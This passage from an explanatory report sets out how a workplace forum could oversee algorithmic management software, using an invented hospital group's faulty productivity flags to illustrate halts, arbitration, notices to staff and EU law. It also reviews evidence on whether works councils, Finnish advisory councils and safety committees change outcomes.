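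The duty also needs protection against empty replies. The person with authority to make the change should sign the reply and respond in it to the forum's figures. If no reply arrives within 20 working days, the recommendation should take effect automatically, so that management cannot block it by not replying.

A time-limited halt can prevent harm while people argue. In the hospital group, it could last 30 working days, long enough for the second meeting and the panel's ruling. Three of the five workforce members should be able to start it, because management could always block a halt that needed a majority of the whole forum. They should have to show evidence of harm, and new evidence to repeat the halt.

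The halt should cover as little of the system as possible. The auditors' sample of 1,000 shifts shows why:

| What stops | Wrong flags prevented | Correct flags lost |
|---|---|---|
| Half-day flags only | 38 | 10 |
| All flags | 46 | 46 |

Stopping the full-day flags as well would prevent only eight more wrong flags and lose 36 more correct ones. Halting the whole rota system would be worse, since wards need a rota. The group should keep the last approved rota, or a way to draw one up by hand, in case the fault is in the shifts.

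Some systems are too important to patients for this kind of halt. If the forum switched off alerts about patients who may be getting worse, a nurse might miss a patient who needs help. The forum could instead leave the alerts on but stop managers from seeing how quickly each nurse responds. The medical director should be able to lift any halt that endangers patients, but should have to explain the danger to the forum the same day.

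Arbitration settles a dispute that neither side will give up, but it can be slow. If the hospital group's case took 15 months to reach a ruling, as Politico's did, the system would produce almost 25,000 wrong flags for half days in that time. A standing panel, chosen before any dispute arises, could start immediately. Its members would also learn how the system works, whereas each new arbitrator would have to start from scratch.

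The Ontario award also shows that arbitrators may see no need for a new rule if an old one seems broad enough. The founding agreement should therefore list what the panel is to weigh, including harm to staff, benefit to patients, cost and whether a less intrusive method would work. It should also allow the panel to impose conditions, because a panel that could only keep or remove the flags could not add a second threshold, which is the obvious solution.

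If the dispute is about a number, the panel could use final-offer arbitration, in which it must choose one side's proposal without changing it. Suppose a full day requires eight completed jobs, and the forum disagrees about how many should count as a half day. The workforce members might want two and management seven. Knowing that the panel might reject an extreme figure, both sides would probably move towards four before the hearing. The method is less suited to questions of principle, since the panel might have to choose between two bad proposals.

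The hospital group would do best to combine these powers according to what is at stake:

| Matter | Forum's power | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| New software, or a new use of it, for hiring, shifts, pay, monitoring or discipline | Consent | It stays off until the panel rules |
| Evidence of harm from a feature already in use | Halt for up to 30 working days | The panel rules before the halt ends |
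| Other systems | Recommendation | Management gives written reasons within 20 working days |

Outside countries with laws like Germany's, management would have to agree to this, and might refuse to give the forum a right of consent. The workforce should then give priority to the time-limited halt and the panel. Management would keep the right to introduce systems, and the panel could overrule an unjustified halt. A nurse wrongly flagged by a system would still have somewhere to challenge the flag before the disciplinary hearing.

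## What workers are told

Suppose the invented hospital group's forum halts the flags for half days. A nurse who received a warning because of such a flag can contest the warning, but only if someone tells her about the halt. Staff need to know what a system records about them, what managers may do with the result, and what the forum has done about the system, which even a detailed description of the software may leave out.

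Staff need to know what the oversight forum does because they are supposed to hold their own representatives to account. In Bovens's terms, the representatives are actors too, and the people who elected them are their forum. The porters' member might have voted for the productivity threshold, missed three meetings, or argued against the threshold every time and lost. A porter can't tell which happened, because the flags arrive in all three cases. Without a record of attendance and votes, staff have only rumour to go on when they elect or recall a representative.

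### What a forum can publish

A forum could give all staff:

- the members' names, whom they represent, how to reach them and how often they attend;
- the agenda, at least a week before each meeting, so that people can send in evidence;
- the system inventory, with a plain description of every system that affects staff;
- each decision, with the reasons and the votes;
- dissents, in the dissenters' own words;
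- incidents, with the number of people affected and what they should do;
- every recommendation, with management's reply and what has changed since.

The forum should record whether management accepted each recommendation and, separately, whether management carried it out. If management accepted nine of twelve recommendations in a year but carried out only four, reporting "75% accepted" would be accurate but misleading.

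Some oversight bodies outside the workplace already publish much of this. The Oversight Board, which reviews decisions by the social media company Meta about users' posts, publishes its reasons and any minority view, and tracks whether Meta carries out its recommendations. The ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police in England publishes minutes and papers about the force's data projects. In 2020 a journalist at the magazine *Wired* used these records to report that a coding error had undermined a system for predicting violent crime. There seems to be no study of what employees, who are not professional journalists, do with the minutes of a workplace AI forum.

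Most staff will not read minutes, so the forum also needs short notices. This one is invented, like the hospital group:

> From Monday 7 June, ward managers will no longer receive productivity flags for half-day shifts. Flags for full days will continue, and the rota will not change. Auditors checked 190 half-day shifts on which people had done enough work and found that the system had wrongly flagged 38 of them, or one in five. For full days it was about one in a hundred. All five workforce members of the AI forum voted for the halt, and two of them also wanted to stop the flags for full days. Management opposed the halt, saying that a separate limit for half days would cost extra and that ward managers can ignore wrong flags. An outside panel will decide by Friday 16 July whether the flags come back. If you have had a warning after working a half day, your representative can have it checked.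 Representatives' names and phone numbers are on the back. You can also ring the forum's message line, day or night, without giving your name.

The notice gives management's argument as well as the workforce's, so readers can judge whether the representatives were right. It leaves out the supplier, the sampling method and the full table of errors, which belong on a longer page. Adams-Prassl lists eleven kinds of information that employers could give each worker about algorithmic management, including the inputs, their weights and the authorities that can help, but he also warns against overloading people. Publishing a short notice and a separate full description is the obvious way to inform workers without overloading them.

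### What the law requires, and from when

The main EU rules on informing workers do not oblige a forum to publish its decisions. They mostly require employers to describe their systems, and they apply from very different dates:

| Law | Who receives information | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Workers subject to a high-risk AI system, and their representatives | 2 December 2027, with exceptions for older systems |
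| Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital platforms, and their representatives | Countries had to pass laws by 2 December 2026, but most have not |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Anyone whose personal data an organisation uses | 25 May 2018 |

*Article 26* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires employers to notify workers before using a high-risk system, but they only have to tell workers that they "will be subject to the use" of it. Another paragraph requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. The hospital group could probably satisfy both requirements with two sentences that didn't mention half days.

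These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes employment. Employers therefore do not yet risk a fine for failing to give this notice. Systems already on the market or in use by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly after it. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

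A private hospital group that already has its rota system might therefore never have to give the notice. If the supplier replaced the fixed threshold with a trained score in 2028, that might count as a significant change. A public group would have until 2030. Either group could argue that the original flag isn't AI.

The law firm Freshfields finds it "not entirely clear" whether Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act creates a separate duty to inform staff or only refers to existing rules. Recital 92, an explanatory passage of the Act, supports the first reading. It describes informing workers as necessary where the conditions for other information duties are not met, and it leaves workers' existing rights intact.

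The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires far more, but only from companies that organise work through apps or websites. They must give workers a concise notice by the first working day, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever a worker asks. The notice must cover the main parameters of automated decisions and their relative importance. Workers' representatives must get a comprehensive version before the company uses a system. If there are no representatives, the company must tell workers directly about decisions likely to lead to new systems or substantial changes to existing ones.

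The directive also comes closest to requiring that workers be told about oversight. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. Platforms must send the representatives information on the evaluation, but workers get it only if they ask, which they are unlikely to do if they have never heard of the evaluation.

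About 43 million people in the EU work through apps. A directive normally gives them no rights against a private company until their own country passes a law to implement it. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed three countries that had done so as of 1 December 2026: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. After the deadline, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) put the number at four. The European Commission urged the rest to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

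For most employees in the EU, the GDPR therefore matters more for now. Employers must tell staff what personal data they collect, why, and who receives it, and employees can request a copy of their own data. Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions already apply to personnel matters. People subject to such decisions can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind them. Having a manager sign the result may not exempt an employer from these rules. In *SCHUFA*, as Adams-Prassl notes, the EU's Court of Justice treated a human's decision as automated because the person had relied heavily on the software's output. A warning that a ward manager issued mainly because of a software flag might also count as automated.

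*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights. Each request reveals only one person's data, so Adams-Prassl proposes that representatives continuously receive machine-readable individual records from every worker who consents, without each worker having to make a request.

These rights may shrink under the Commission's plan to amend the GDPR. Turki reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the plan would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. The governments' version, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), is a negotiating position and not yet law. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, it would at least keep the present definition of personal data.

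Germany's Works Constitution Act requires the works council to call a meeting of all staff every quarter and report on its activities. Staff can put motions to the council and comment on its decisions. The council's own meetings are private. Outside Europe, whether workers are even told about a new system often depends on a contract, as it does for Kaiser Permanente's nurses in California.

### Trade secrets and the duty of confidentiality

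Staff need to know that the system counts completed jobs, that the limit is the same for half days, and that a flag can lead to a warning. Suppliers may object that describing their software would help competitors. This is a fair reason to protect source code and the details of a trained model, but staff seldom need either. The limit isn't the supplier's secret, since the head of workforce planning set it.

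The EU's Court of Justice considered how far trade secrets limit a person's right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about automated credit scoring. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two interests, according to Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)*. Lawyersweek's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria* adds that national law may not deny access automatically whenever a trade secret is at stake. The judgment concerns individuals' requests for their own data and gives a forum no right to publish anything. But a forum can copy the method by having the supplier mark the exact passages it considers secret and explain why, and letting the neutral chair decide.

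By law, works council members in Germany may not disclose or exploit trade or business secrets that they learn through their office and that the employer has expressly declared confidential. This duty continues after they leave the council, and a breach can lead to a fine or up to a year in prison. Members can still discuss the secrets with one another. The duty covers only information that really is secret, so an employer cannot impose it just by marking a document confidential.

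Even so, a nurse without legal training may say nothing rather than risk prosecution. The hospital group's forum could avoid this by agreeing at the end of each meeting what members may tell their colleagues. Members could share anything that nobody had marked as confidential by then. Adams-Prassl suggests a similar division for annual impact assessments. The public would see a version without confidential technical and commercial details, while worker representatives and regulators would see everything.

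### Security, personal data, gaming and frank discussion

The forum should wait until the IT department has fixed a weakness in the rota software before telling staff about it, because publishing it earlier could help someone break in. It should then tell staff what happened and whether it exposed their data. But "security" can also cover software that monitors employees. In *Algorithmic Governance and Co-determination in Norway*, Kuldova and Rudningen (2024) used interviews, focus groups, documents and fieldwork to study white-collar workers and union representatives in finance and the news media. Finance companies there commonly have agreements with unions about performance data, but these don't cover cybersecurity systems, even though those systems collect invasive data. Union representatives often didn't know which systems their employer used. The hospital group can keep a security tool's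 settings secret, but should tell staff that the tool exists, what kinds of data it collects and who sees that data.

Personal data are a stronger reason for secrecy, because publication could hurt the people the forum is supposed to protect. Removing names is often not enough. Suppose a ward has eleven full-time nurses and one part-timer. If the forum reports 14 flags for the ward and 9 for its full-time staff, anyone can work out that the part-timer got 5. The forum should publish figures only for groups of at least ten, and check that nobody can find a smaller group's figure by subtraction. It should also ask the people involved in an incident before describing what happened to them.

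Managers may also worry that staff will game a measure once they know how it works. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) describes "coffee badging", in which employees required to attend the office swipe in and soon leave. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours. At the hospital group, a porter who knew the system counts jobs could log one trip as two.

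An oversight forum should publish any rule that can lead to discipline, because people cannot meet a standard they don't know. Staff usually work out roughly what a system counts, so secrecy mostly disadvantages new staff and agency workers, who have fewer colleagues to ask. If staff can avoid a flag by splitting a trip in two, the number of jobs is also a poor measure of work. The forum should keep secret only the checks for cheating, such as which shifts the auditors will examine next month.

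Minutes that attribute every remark can discourage frank discussion. A manager may not admit to having bought the wrong product, and a nurse may not suggest a compromise that colleagues would dislike. Members need some privacy to change their minds, but workers need to know what position their representatives finally took. The forum could publish how each workforce member voted and why, without recording who said what in the discussion. Vote totals might be enough for management's members, since staff don't elect them. A medical director who sided with the workforce would then not be named in the published results, though the other managers in the room would know about the vote.

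These limits lead to different levels of access:

| Subject | All staff | Forum members | Outside experts and auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's model | What data it uses and what it predicts | Documentation and test results | The same, and a test copy of the system |
| Productivity flags | The rule, the limit and what managers may do with a flag | Proposals to change them | The settings in the live system |
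| Flag statistics | Figures for groups of at least ten | Full tables without names | Single shifts, with codes instead of names |
| Security faults | What happened, after the repair | The risk to staff, and the date of the repair | Technical details |
| Meetings | Decisions, reasons and votes | Full minutes | Minutes on their subject |

Every employee should also be able to see their own flags, whatever the table allows others to see. Each restriction should have an end date, because there is little reason to keep details of a contract negotiation secret once the group has signed.

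The London campaign group Privacy International (2025) wants workers to be able to test algorithms as well as read about them. Companies could provide a separate copy of the system or realistic artificial data for these tests. It considers public access ideal, but accepts that a company might admit only workers' representative bodies and recognised researchers. It insists on repeated tests, which makes sense for software that the supplier updates several times a year. The hospital group could go a little further at low cost by adding an intranet page where anyone could enter an imaginary shift and see whether the system would flag it, so that a nurse who entered a half day would quickly find the error.

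### How record-keeping changes behaviour

A forum that publishes its reasons needs records, and keeping them can change the work they describe. Chappidi and colleagues call this effect "accountability capture". They build on Philip Agre's argument from the 1990s that computers can track an activity only after someone has reorganised it into units that a computer can record.

The process has five steps. Suppose the hospital group's forum wants to know what ward managers do with flags. Someone first studies how managers handle flags (analysis) and divides the work into actions such as "accept" and "dismiss" (articulation). The group then tells managers to choose one action for every flag (imposition) and adds two buttons to the software (instrumentation). Later it examines the clicks and adjusts the categories (elaboration). The forum now has figures, but there is no button for a manager who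 talked to the porter, learned about the broken lift and reported it. Managers may start to change how they handle flags to fit the buttons.

Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the change positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the records. One described people who altered data in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit.

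In 47% of cases, organisations also used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, while only 18% of respondents saw the reuse of data as a concern. Such reuse is a serious risk for a forum, because management could use a log of reports from wards to see who complains most, and a record of dismissed flags to judge which managers are too lenient.

The survey doesn't show how often this happens because of oversight. The researchers recruited people with software experience through an online platform, and most had no more than five years in their role. They described other employees' behaviour, and the questions covered all kinds of record-keeping. The most common purpose, at 74%, was checking or improving the system itself, while 31% kept records to comply with the law. Some of the surveillance would probably have existed without outside demand for accountability.

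Still, the precautions are easy to take. The hospital group's founding agreement should forbid managers from using the forum's records to assess or discipline anyone, and the forum should store the names of people who report problems separately from the reports. The auditors should check randomly chosen past weeks, using the software's automatic logs, so that nobody can tidy up the figures beforehand. Chappidi and colleagues also suggest checking regularly whether the records still describe the work properly. A ward manager could do that with the forum once a year, and might ask for a third button if two are no longer enough to describe the work.

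### Night shifts, languages and staff without computers

A notice on the intranet will reach administrative staff within hours but may never reach porters and cleaners, many of whom have no desk or work email. Agency workers may lose access to the group's network between bookings. The forum should therefore put paper notices beside the rotas, where people already look, and text anyone who agrees to it. Staffing firms should pass notices on to everyone they have sent to the group in the past three months.

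Plain wording helps most readers, including those whose first language isn't English. The forum should also translate notices into the languages staff most commonly speak, and record them for a phone line so that people who have difficulty reading can listen. A chatbot can draft a translation, but a staff member who speaks the language should check it, because a mistake about whether the flags have stopped or only the warnings have could lead to someone losing their job.

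People are more likely to ask questions when they hear news in person. A ten-minute briefing every quarter for all 4,000 staff would take about 2,670 hours a year, more than the 1,656 hours that the elected members, panel and peer advisers need in total. A two-minute announcement at shift changes would take about 530 hours and also reach the night staff. The group could save the longer briefings for decisions that affect people's shifts, pay or discipline, and hold one of them at night.

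Staff need a way to reply to the forum. They could speak to a peer adviser, leave a message on the phone line or put a card in a locked box that only the forum's workforce members can open. Replying on the handheld devices would be convenient, but porters may not trust the device that counts their jobs with a complaint. Under the Platform Work Directive, platforms must let workers contact one another and their representatives privately, and may not monitor what they write. The hospital group should promise its staff the same protections.

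Every reply should go into the shared log with a number. A night nurse who wants to stay anonymous can then ring back, quote the number and hear what the forum did. The next notice should answer the most common questions, including those where the answer is no. To stop members ignoring an awkward subject, the rules could require them to discuss anything raised by 100 employees or by a tenth of any occupational group. That would let 20 agency workers put an item on the agenda.

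The forum can also check whether its notices reach workers. A week after announcing the halt, a member could ask 20 people on different shifts whether half-day flags were still running. If most of the night porters didn't know, the forum should change how it informs them before treating their silence as agreement.

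## Whether such bodies change outcomes

No published study seems to have compared workplace AI at similar employers with and without a standing oversight forum. An Oxford project running from November 2025 to September 2028 may come close. It is combining company records with employer surveys to find out how German works councils affect the kind of AI that firms adopt. *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, the Oxford Internet Institute's description of the project, says the influence of worker voice on AI "remains largely unstudied". For now, the evidence comes from case studies, surveys and research on older bodies such as safety committees.

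### What would count as success

A successful forum would keep harmful systems away from staff, improve their jobs, make the remaining systems work better and give staff good reason to trust them. The number of systems a forum blocks is a poor measure of success. A forum could block ten useful systems, or block none because managers had stopped proposing bad ones.

The invented hospital group could instead track how many satisfactory half-day shifts the system flags, how many warnings managers withdraw, how the rota divides night shifts between full-time and part-time staff, and how often wards are short-staffed. It could also ask staff whether they trust the flags, but it would need to compare their answers with the auditors' figures. If trust rose while the system still flagged a fifth of satisfactory half-day shifts, the forum would have persuaded people to trust a bad system.

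### Why simple comparisons mislead

Employers with strong worker representation differ from others in many ways. In Germany in 2015, 9% of workers in plants with 5 to 50 employees had a works council, compared with 89% in plants with more than 500, according to figures cited in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025). Plants with works councils are also more productive and pay better on average. If their AI systems caused less harm, the reason could be the works council, a bigger IT department or better managers.

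Employers that use AI are also atypical. Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB, 2026) reports that generative AI is especially common in large workplaces, young workplaces and knowledge-intensive services.

This selection problem can also make forums look worse than they are. Liu, Burns and colleagues (2010) found in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* that firms with higher injury rates were more likely to join the state's programme for safety committees. Anyone who only compared injury rates might have concluded that the committees increased injuries. Similarly, an employer might set up an AI forum because its rota software had already caused a scandal.

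Economists often deal with this by comparing changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the hospital group starts a forum, and another invented group with the same software does not. Auditors count the wrong flags per 1,000 half-day shifts:

| | Before | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with a forum | 190 | 60 | -130 |
| Group without a forum | 150 | 110 | -40 |

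Wrong flags fell by 130 in the group with the forum and by 40 in the other group. Both groups received a software update, which probably caused some of the fall. If the groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the best estimate is that the forum prevented 90 wrong flags, the difference between the two falls. Comparing only the later figures would suggest 50, because it ignores the groups' different starting levels. The estimate of 90 would be wrong if the group with the forum had also hired a better head of workforce planning that year. With only two groups, the difference could also be chance.

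### Case studies of AI at work

Case studies can trace a dispute in enough detail to show why management changed its mind. *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2023) compares contact centres at two similar telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. At both companies, worker representatives acted to prevent remote monitoring and workforce management software from reducing employees' privacy and their freedom to decide how to work.

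The worker representatives at the two workplaces relied on different sources of power, including co-determination rights, data protection law and habits of cooperation. When the Norwegian union and management could not agree about a monitoring system, the union went to the national data protection authority, which ruled that the system broke the law. Management then returned to negotiations. This is encouraging for forums without a veto, if a regulator is willing to act. But both workplaces had worker representatives, so the comparison cannot show what management would have done without them.

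*Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (Doellgast, Kämpf and Langes, 2026) investigates the conditions for worker influence by comparing how works councils at three German technology companies tried to shape the adoption and use of AI tools. The same national law covers all three companies, so differences between them must have other causes, such as the works council's strategy or the company's business. The comparison is therefore useful to a works council deciding how to use its rights, but it cannot measure the effect of having those rights, because all three councils have them.

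The widest collection of cases is Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025), in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization. It covers negotiation, consultation and exchange of information on five continents, including disputes involving American actors, hotel workers in Las Vegas and content moderators in Kenya. The researchers conclude that such efforts are more effective under three conditions:

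- Employers cannot easily escape their obligations to staff, for example because minimum standards also cover suppliers, or because the company needs its workers' skills.
- Workers have support for acting collectively.
- Unions practise inclusive solidarity, meaning that they also defend people outside their core membership.

The hospital group's forum has a weakness under the first condition. It might win a fair threshold for porters, but management might then move most of them to a staffing firm with its own software, leaving the rule in force but protecting hardly anyone.

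The three conditions are plausible, but the cases do not properly test them. The researchers took the framework from an earlier book by Doellgast and used it to interpret the cases. They also looked for examples of dialogue, so the collection contains little evidence about workplaces where nobody consulted the staff. The conditions also often occur together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. A German company, for example, may have strong employment protection, a powerful works council and an industry-wide union.

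### What surveys can tell

*Mehr Arbeit, weniger Jobs?* (Pusch, Kudic and Agyepong, 2026) uses surveys of German works councils and their public-sector equivalents from 2023 and 2025. According to Böckler Impuls (2026), a newsletter from a foundation close to the German unions, each wave covered about 3,700 workplaces. The newsletter also reports that about a tenth of the private-sector workplaces, and a slightly smaller share of the public-sector ones, had introduced AI during the study period.

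Just over half of the representatives at workplaces with AI saw no change in how hard people worked. In the private sector, about a third thought AI had reduced the workload, and half as many thought AI had increased it. In 2025, 5.5% of private-sector works councils expected AI to lead to job cuts, down from 8% two years earlier, and 12.5% expected it to create jobs. In the public sector, almost nobody still expected cuts.

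Pusch and his co-authors suspect that AI has different effects where works councils help introduce it. They also point to extensive training in the workplaces they studied. The foundation's research director, Bettina Kohlrausch, goes a little further and says co-determination seems to be an important factor in using AI constructively.

The survey cannot show whether worker representation affected outcomes, because it included no workplaces without it for comparison. The numbers are also small. If a tenth of the 3,700 workplaces introduced AI, 5.5% of those 370 is only about 20 workplaces. A few more works councils giving pessimistic answers could have reversed the apparent improvement since 2023. Many job cuts might also come later, after companies have learned what the systems can do.

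The best American survey is in Hertel-Fernandez (2026), *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*. The polling company YouGov interviewed 1,634 union members for it in January and February 2025. YouGov asked whether their contracts required employers using electronic monitoring and automated tracking tools to do any of six things: announce the tools, explain how they would use the data, limit what they collected, let workers see their data, let them correct it, and let them dispute decisions based on it.

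Thirty-eight percent of respondents reported at least one of the six clauses in the survey, and 42% did not know. Notice clauses were the most common, at 23%. None of the six creates a committee, so the survey cannot separate the effect of a forum from that of other protections. The survey also covered bargaining committees, but these negotiate the contract and need not oversee anything afterwards.

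Members who reported more clauses in their contracts also tended to report more influence over technology. In the survey's appendix (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2026), each additional clause is associated with a score 0.31 points higher on a five-point scale of influence. The difference falls to 0.21 after adjusting for workers' characteristics, sector and union. Hertel-Fernandez does not treat this as cause and effect. Someone who follows union affairs closely may know more about the contract and also feel more influential, whatever the contract contains.

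Clauses on notice, explanation, access and correction were linked with a greater sense of influence, but limits on data collection and a right to dispute decisions were not. Limits may still be useful, because a nurse may never notice the data that a contract stopped her employer from collecting. About a quarter of the members said they understood how tracking tools affected their jobs but disagreed that they had meaningful input into technology at work.

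### Counting agreements

It is easier to count agreements about AI than to find out whether they work. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025) brings together several counts:

| Where | What researchers or officials counted |
|---|---|
| Service unions in 32 European countries | 20% had an agreement that addressed AI, and 42% were discussing or negotiating about it |
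| France | 242 company agreements in the sectors studied mentioned AI, in 331 paragraphs |
| Spain | 110 of 1,773 agreements regulated new technologies in 2023, though perhaps fewer dealt with AI specifically |
| Germany | A 2024 study found eight examples with clauses on AI |

The first row comes from a survey of unions in UNI Europa, a European federation of service unions, for a report that also includes an analysis of 31 agreements. The German figure is older than Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's survey, which covered 31 companies with AI agreements.

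On average, the French agreements each contain fewer than one and a half paragraphs about AI. Some of those paragraphs may matter a great deal, but others may only promise training. An agreement between the Danish cleaning platform Hilfr and the union 3F is more specific. The company takes full responsibility for its algorithms' decisions, has to explain and justify them, and accepts that workers can contest them through Denmark's labour dispute system. To judge the agreement's effect, researchers would need to know how many cleaners contested a decision, how many won and whether Hilfr changed the algorithm afterwards.

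### Works councils and industrial robots

Research on older technology allows better comparisons. Findeisen and his co-authors studied German production workers whose plants installed industrial robots for the first time between 2015 and 2018. They paired these workers with similar workers in plants that had never used robots, giving a sample of 17,721 people in 718 plants. Both workers in a pair had a works council, or neither did. The researchers then checked whether robots had a different effect in plants with and without works councils.

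Workers whose employer had installed robots were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay at the plant than their matched counterparts if the plant had a works council, but not if it had none. Older workers benefited most, because they found it hardest to get another job after leaving. Works councils also raised wages by about 3.5% for older workers and those in routine manual jobs, mainly by preventing pay cuts.

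Plants with works councils also trained a larger share of their workers than other plants did. The gap was about 5 percentage points before the robots arrived, grew to about 15 points during adoption and later returned to 5. The works councils did not hinder the adoption of robots. Plants that had them bought better robots, though not more of them, and their productivity grew faster afterwards.

Works councils did not affect retention where staff were hard to replace, because employers there already wanted to keep them. A forum at the hospital group might therefore do less to protect the jobs of nurses, who are hard to recruit, than those of porters.

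This is strong evidence that representation can change how a company introduces technology. Plants with works councils may still have had better managers, who would have trained and kept their workers anyway. Findeisen and his co-authors found that plant size and other investments did not explain the results, but they could not rule out every other difference between plants.

The results apply only partly to AI. An industrial robot mostly takes over manual tasks, while the hospital group's rota system schedules staff and flags some of them. The study measured jobs, wages and training, not surveillance or unfair discipline. German works councils can delay dismissals and have a say over monitoring and working hours, so an advisory forum might achieve much less.

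### Finland's advisory bodies

Advisory forums have a closer precedent in Finland. A 1991 law gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to be represented in company decisions. Workers and managers could negotiate the form of representation, and most chose an advisory council. If they could not agree, workers could claim 20% of the seats on the board or a management body. In a survey and interviews, representatives said their role was to improve communication and cooperation, and did not think it gave them direct power over decisions.

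Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024), in *Voice at Work*, compared firms above and below the limit of 150 employees, before and after the law. This comparison is more convincing than one between firms that did and did not volunteer, because firms could hardly have chosen their size in response to a law passed years later. Productivity per worker rose by about 7% in the firms the law covered, with a margin of error from under 1% to about 14%. The share of workers who lost their jobs and became unemployed or left the workforce fell by about 2 percentage points, or 14%.

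The law had no clear effect on how many people quit for another job, and none on sickness absence. Workers' ratings of their jobs improved slightly. When Finland extended shop-floor representation to smaller firms in 2008, the effects were more limited.

So a body that can only talk to management may still achieve something. But Finland was in a deep recession in the early 1990s, and layoffs were a widespread worry. Representatives who warned of the damage a layoff would do, or passed on bad news before it became a rumour, may have been unusually useful then. An AI forum deals with a narrower subject, and the managers it talks to may know much less about their own systems.

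### Co-determination in general

Research on co-determination finds small effects. *What Does Codetermination Do?*, by Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, reviews studies of worker representation on company boards and on the shop floor. It concludes that representation raises wages by between 0 and 1.5%, may slightly reduce layoffs and make workers more satisfied, and has no effect, or a small positive one, on investment, productivity and profits. A study of German companies, summarised by the Cato Institute, used a 1994 law that abolished worker-elected directors in most new stock corporations but kept them in existing ones. It found no measurable effect on wages.

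These results weaken both the argument that worker influence deters investors and the hope that it will transform working life. Jäger and his co-authors suggest three explanations for the small effects, each with a different implication for AI forums.

One explanation is that the representatives have too little power. Most of those surveyed felt they had no real say in decisions. If so, an advisory forum will probably achieve little, and one with a right of consent might achieve more. However, there is little good evidence on stronger forms of representation, such as equal seats for workers on the boards of German coal and steel companies.

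Another explanation is that European managers often involve workers informally, even where no law requires it. If so, a forum would add little except at companies whose managers don't already consult workers. A third explanation is that unions, industry-wide agreements and employment law have already dealt with the worst problems. In that case, a forum could have larger effects in the United States, for better or worse, because those protections are weaker there.

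None of these studies measured how long companies took to introduce software, so they cannot settle whether a veto over AI causes costly delays.

### The record of safety committees

Joint health and safety committees resemble AI forums more closely in their daily work. On these committees, workers and managers examine hazards, recommend changes and check whether anyone has made them. Injuries are also easier to count than most harms from algorithmic management.

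Since 1994, Pennsylvania has given firms with a certified safety committee a 5% discount on their insurance against work injuries. Liu and colleagues used state records to compare participating firms with similar firms outside the programme. They found no detectable effect on injury rates overall, because so many participating firms broke the programme's rules, including the requirement to train committee members. Injury rates did fall at firms that met the training requirement.

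According to RAND's summary of Liu and colleagues' 2008 working paper, the programme probably prevents injuries when firms follow it. That is plausible, but firms that train their committees probably also take other safety measures, such as repairing machines, and those could be what prevents the injuries. The study gives better evidence that a certificate achieves nothing by itself. If a government offered employers a discount for having an AI forum, it should expect some to set one up, collect the discount and ignore the forum.

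*Uneven Protection at Work During COVID-19* summarises research from Ontario describing committees that exist only on paper and workers who do not know who represents them. Committees there and elsewhere work best when unions support the worker members, members have time for training, and they can take unresolved problems to someone else, such as an inspector. AI forums can easily copy the first two conditions, but the third is harder because few places have an inspector whose job is to examine rota software.

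Holness, Hayes and colleagues (2016), in *Joint health and safety committees*, found very little research on how effective these committees are in healthcare. According to *The everyday functioning of joint health and safety committees in unionized workplaces*, most studies of safety committees concentrate on results such as injury rates and compensation claims, so little is known about what happens in their meetings. An AI forum has even less to copy, because a safety committee can see a wet floor, while the forum needs data and often a supplier's help to find out that the system flags half-day shifts too often.

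### How forums fail

Ontario's paper committees are the clearest example of committees that met without achieving anything. A forum that meets regularly can fail in the same way if nobody follows up on its recommendations. If the hospital group's forum publishes what management did about each recommendation, staff will be able to see when nobody has followed up.

A forum can also lend its approval to a decision that managers have already made. Frontline negotiators at Kaiser Permanente described late consultation, which is similar, but nobody seems to have documented a case in which management used an AI forum's approval against staff. The risk is easy to monitor by checking dates. If the supplier's contract is dated before members received the documents, their approval should not count as consent to the purchase.

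Deutsche Telekom's works council had to deal with more than 100 IT items in some meetings before it changed its procedure. An overloaded forum may approve items it has not read, and its minutes will look the same as those of a forum that read everything. The hospital group's members could record the hours they spent on each full review. If a review that should take six hours took one, they would need more time or fewer systems.

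Members can lose their independence through favours as well as threats. In 2008 a German court sentenced Klaus Volkert, a former head of Volkswagen's works council, to prison in a case about secret bonuses from the company. German law protects works council members well against dismissal, but that protection did not prevent the bonuses. An AI forum could require its workforce members to declare any bonus, promotion or trip they receive from management or a supplier, and publish the declarations to the staff who elected them.

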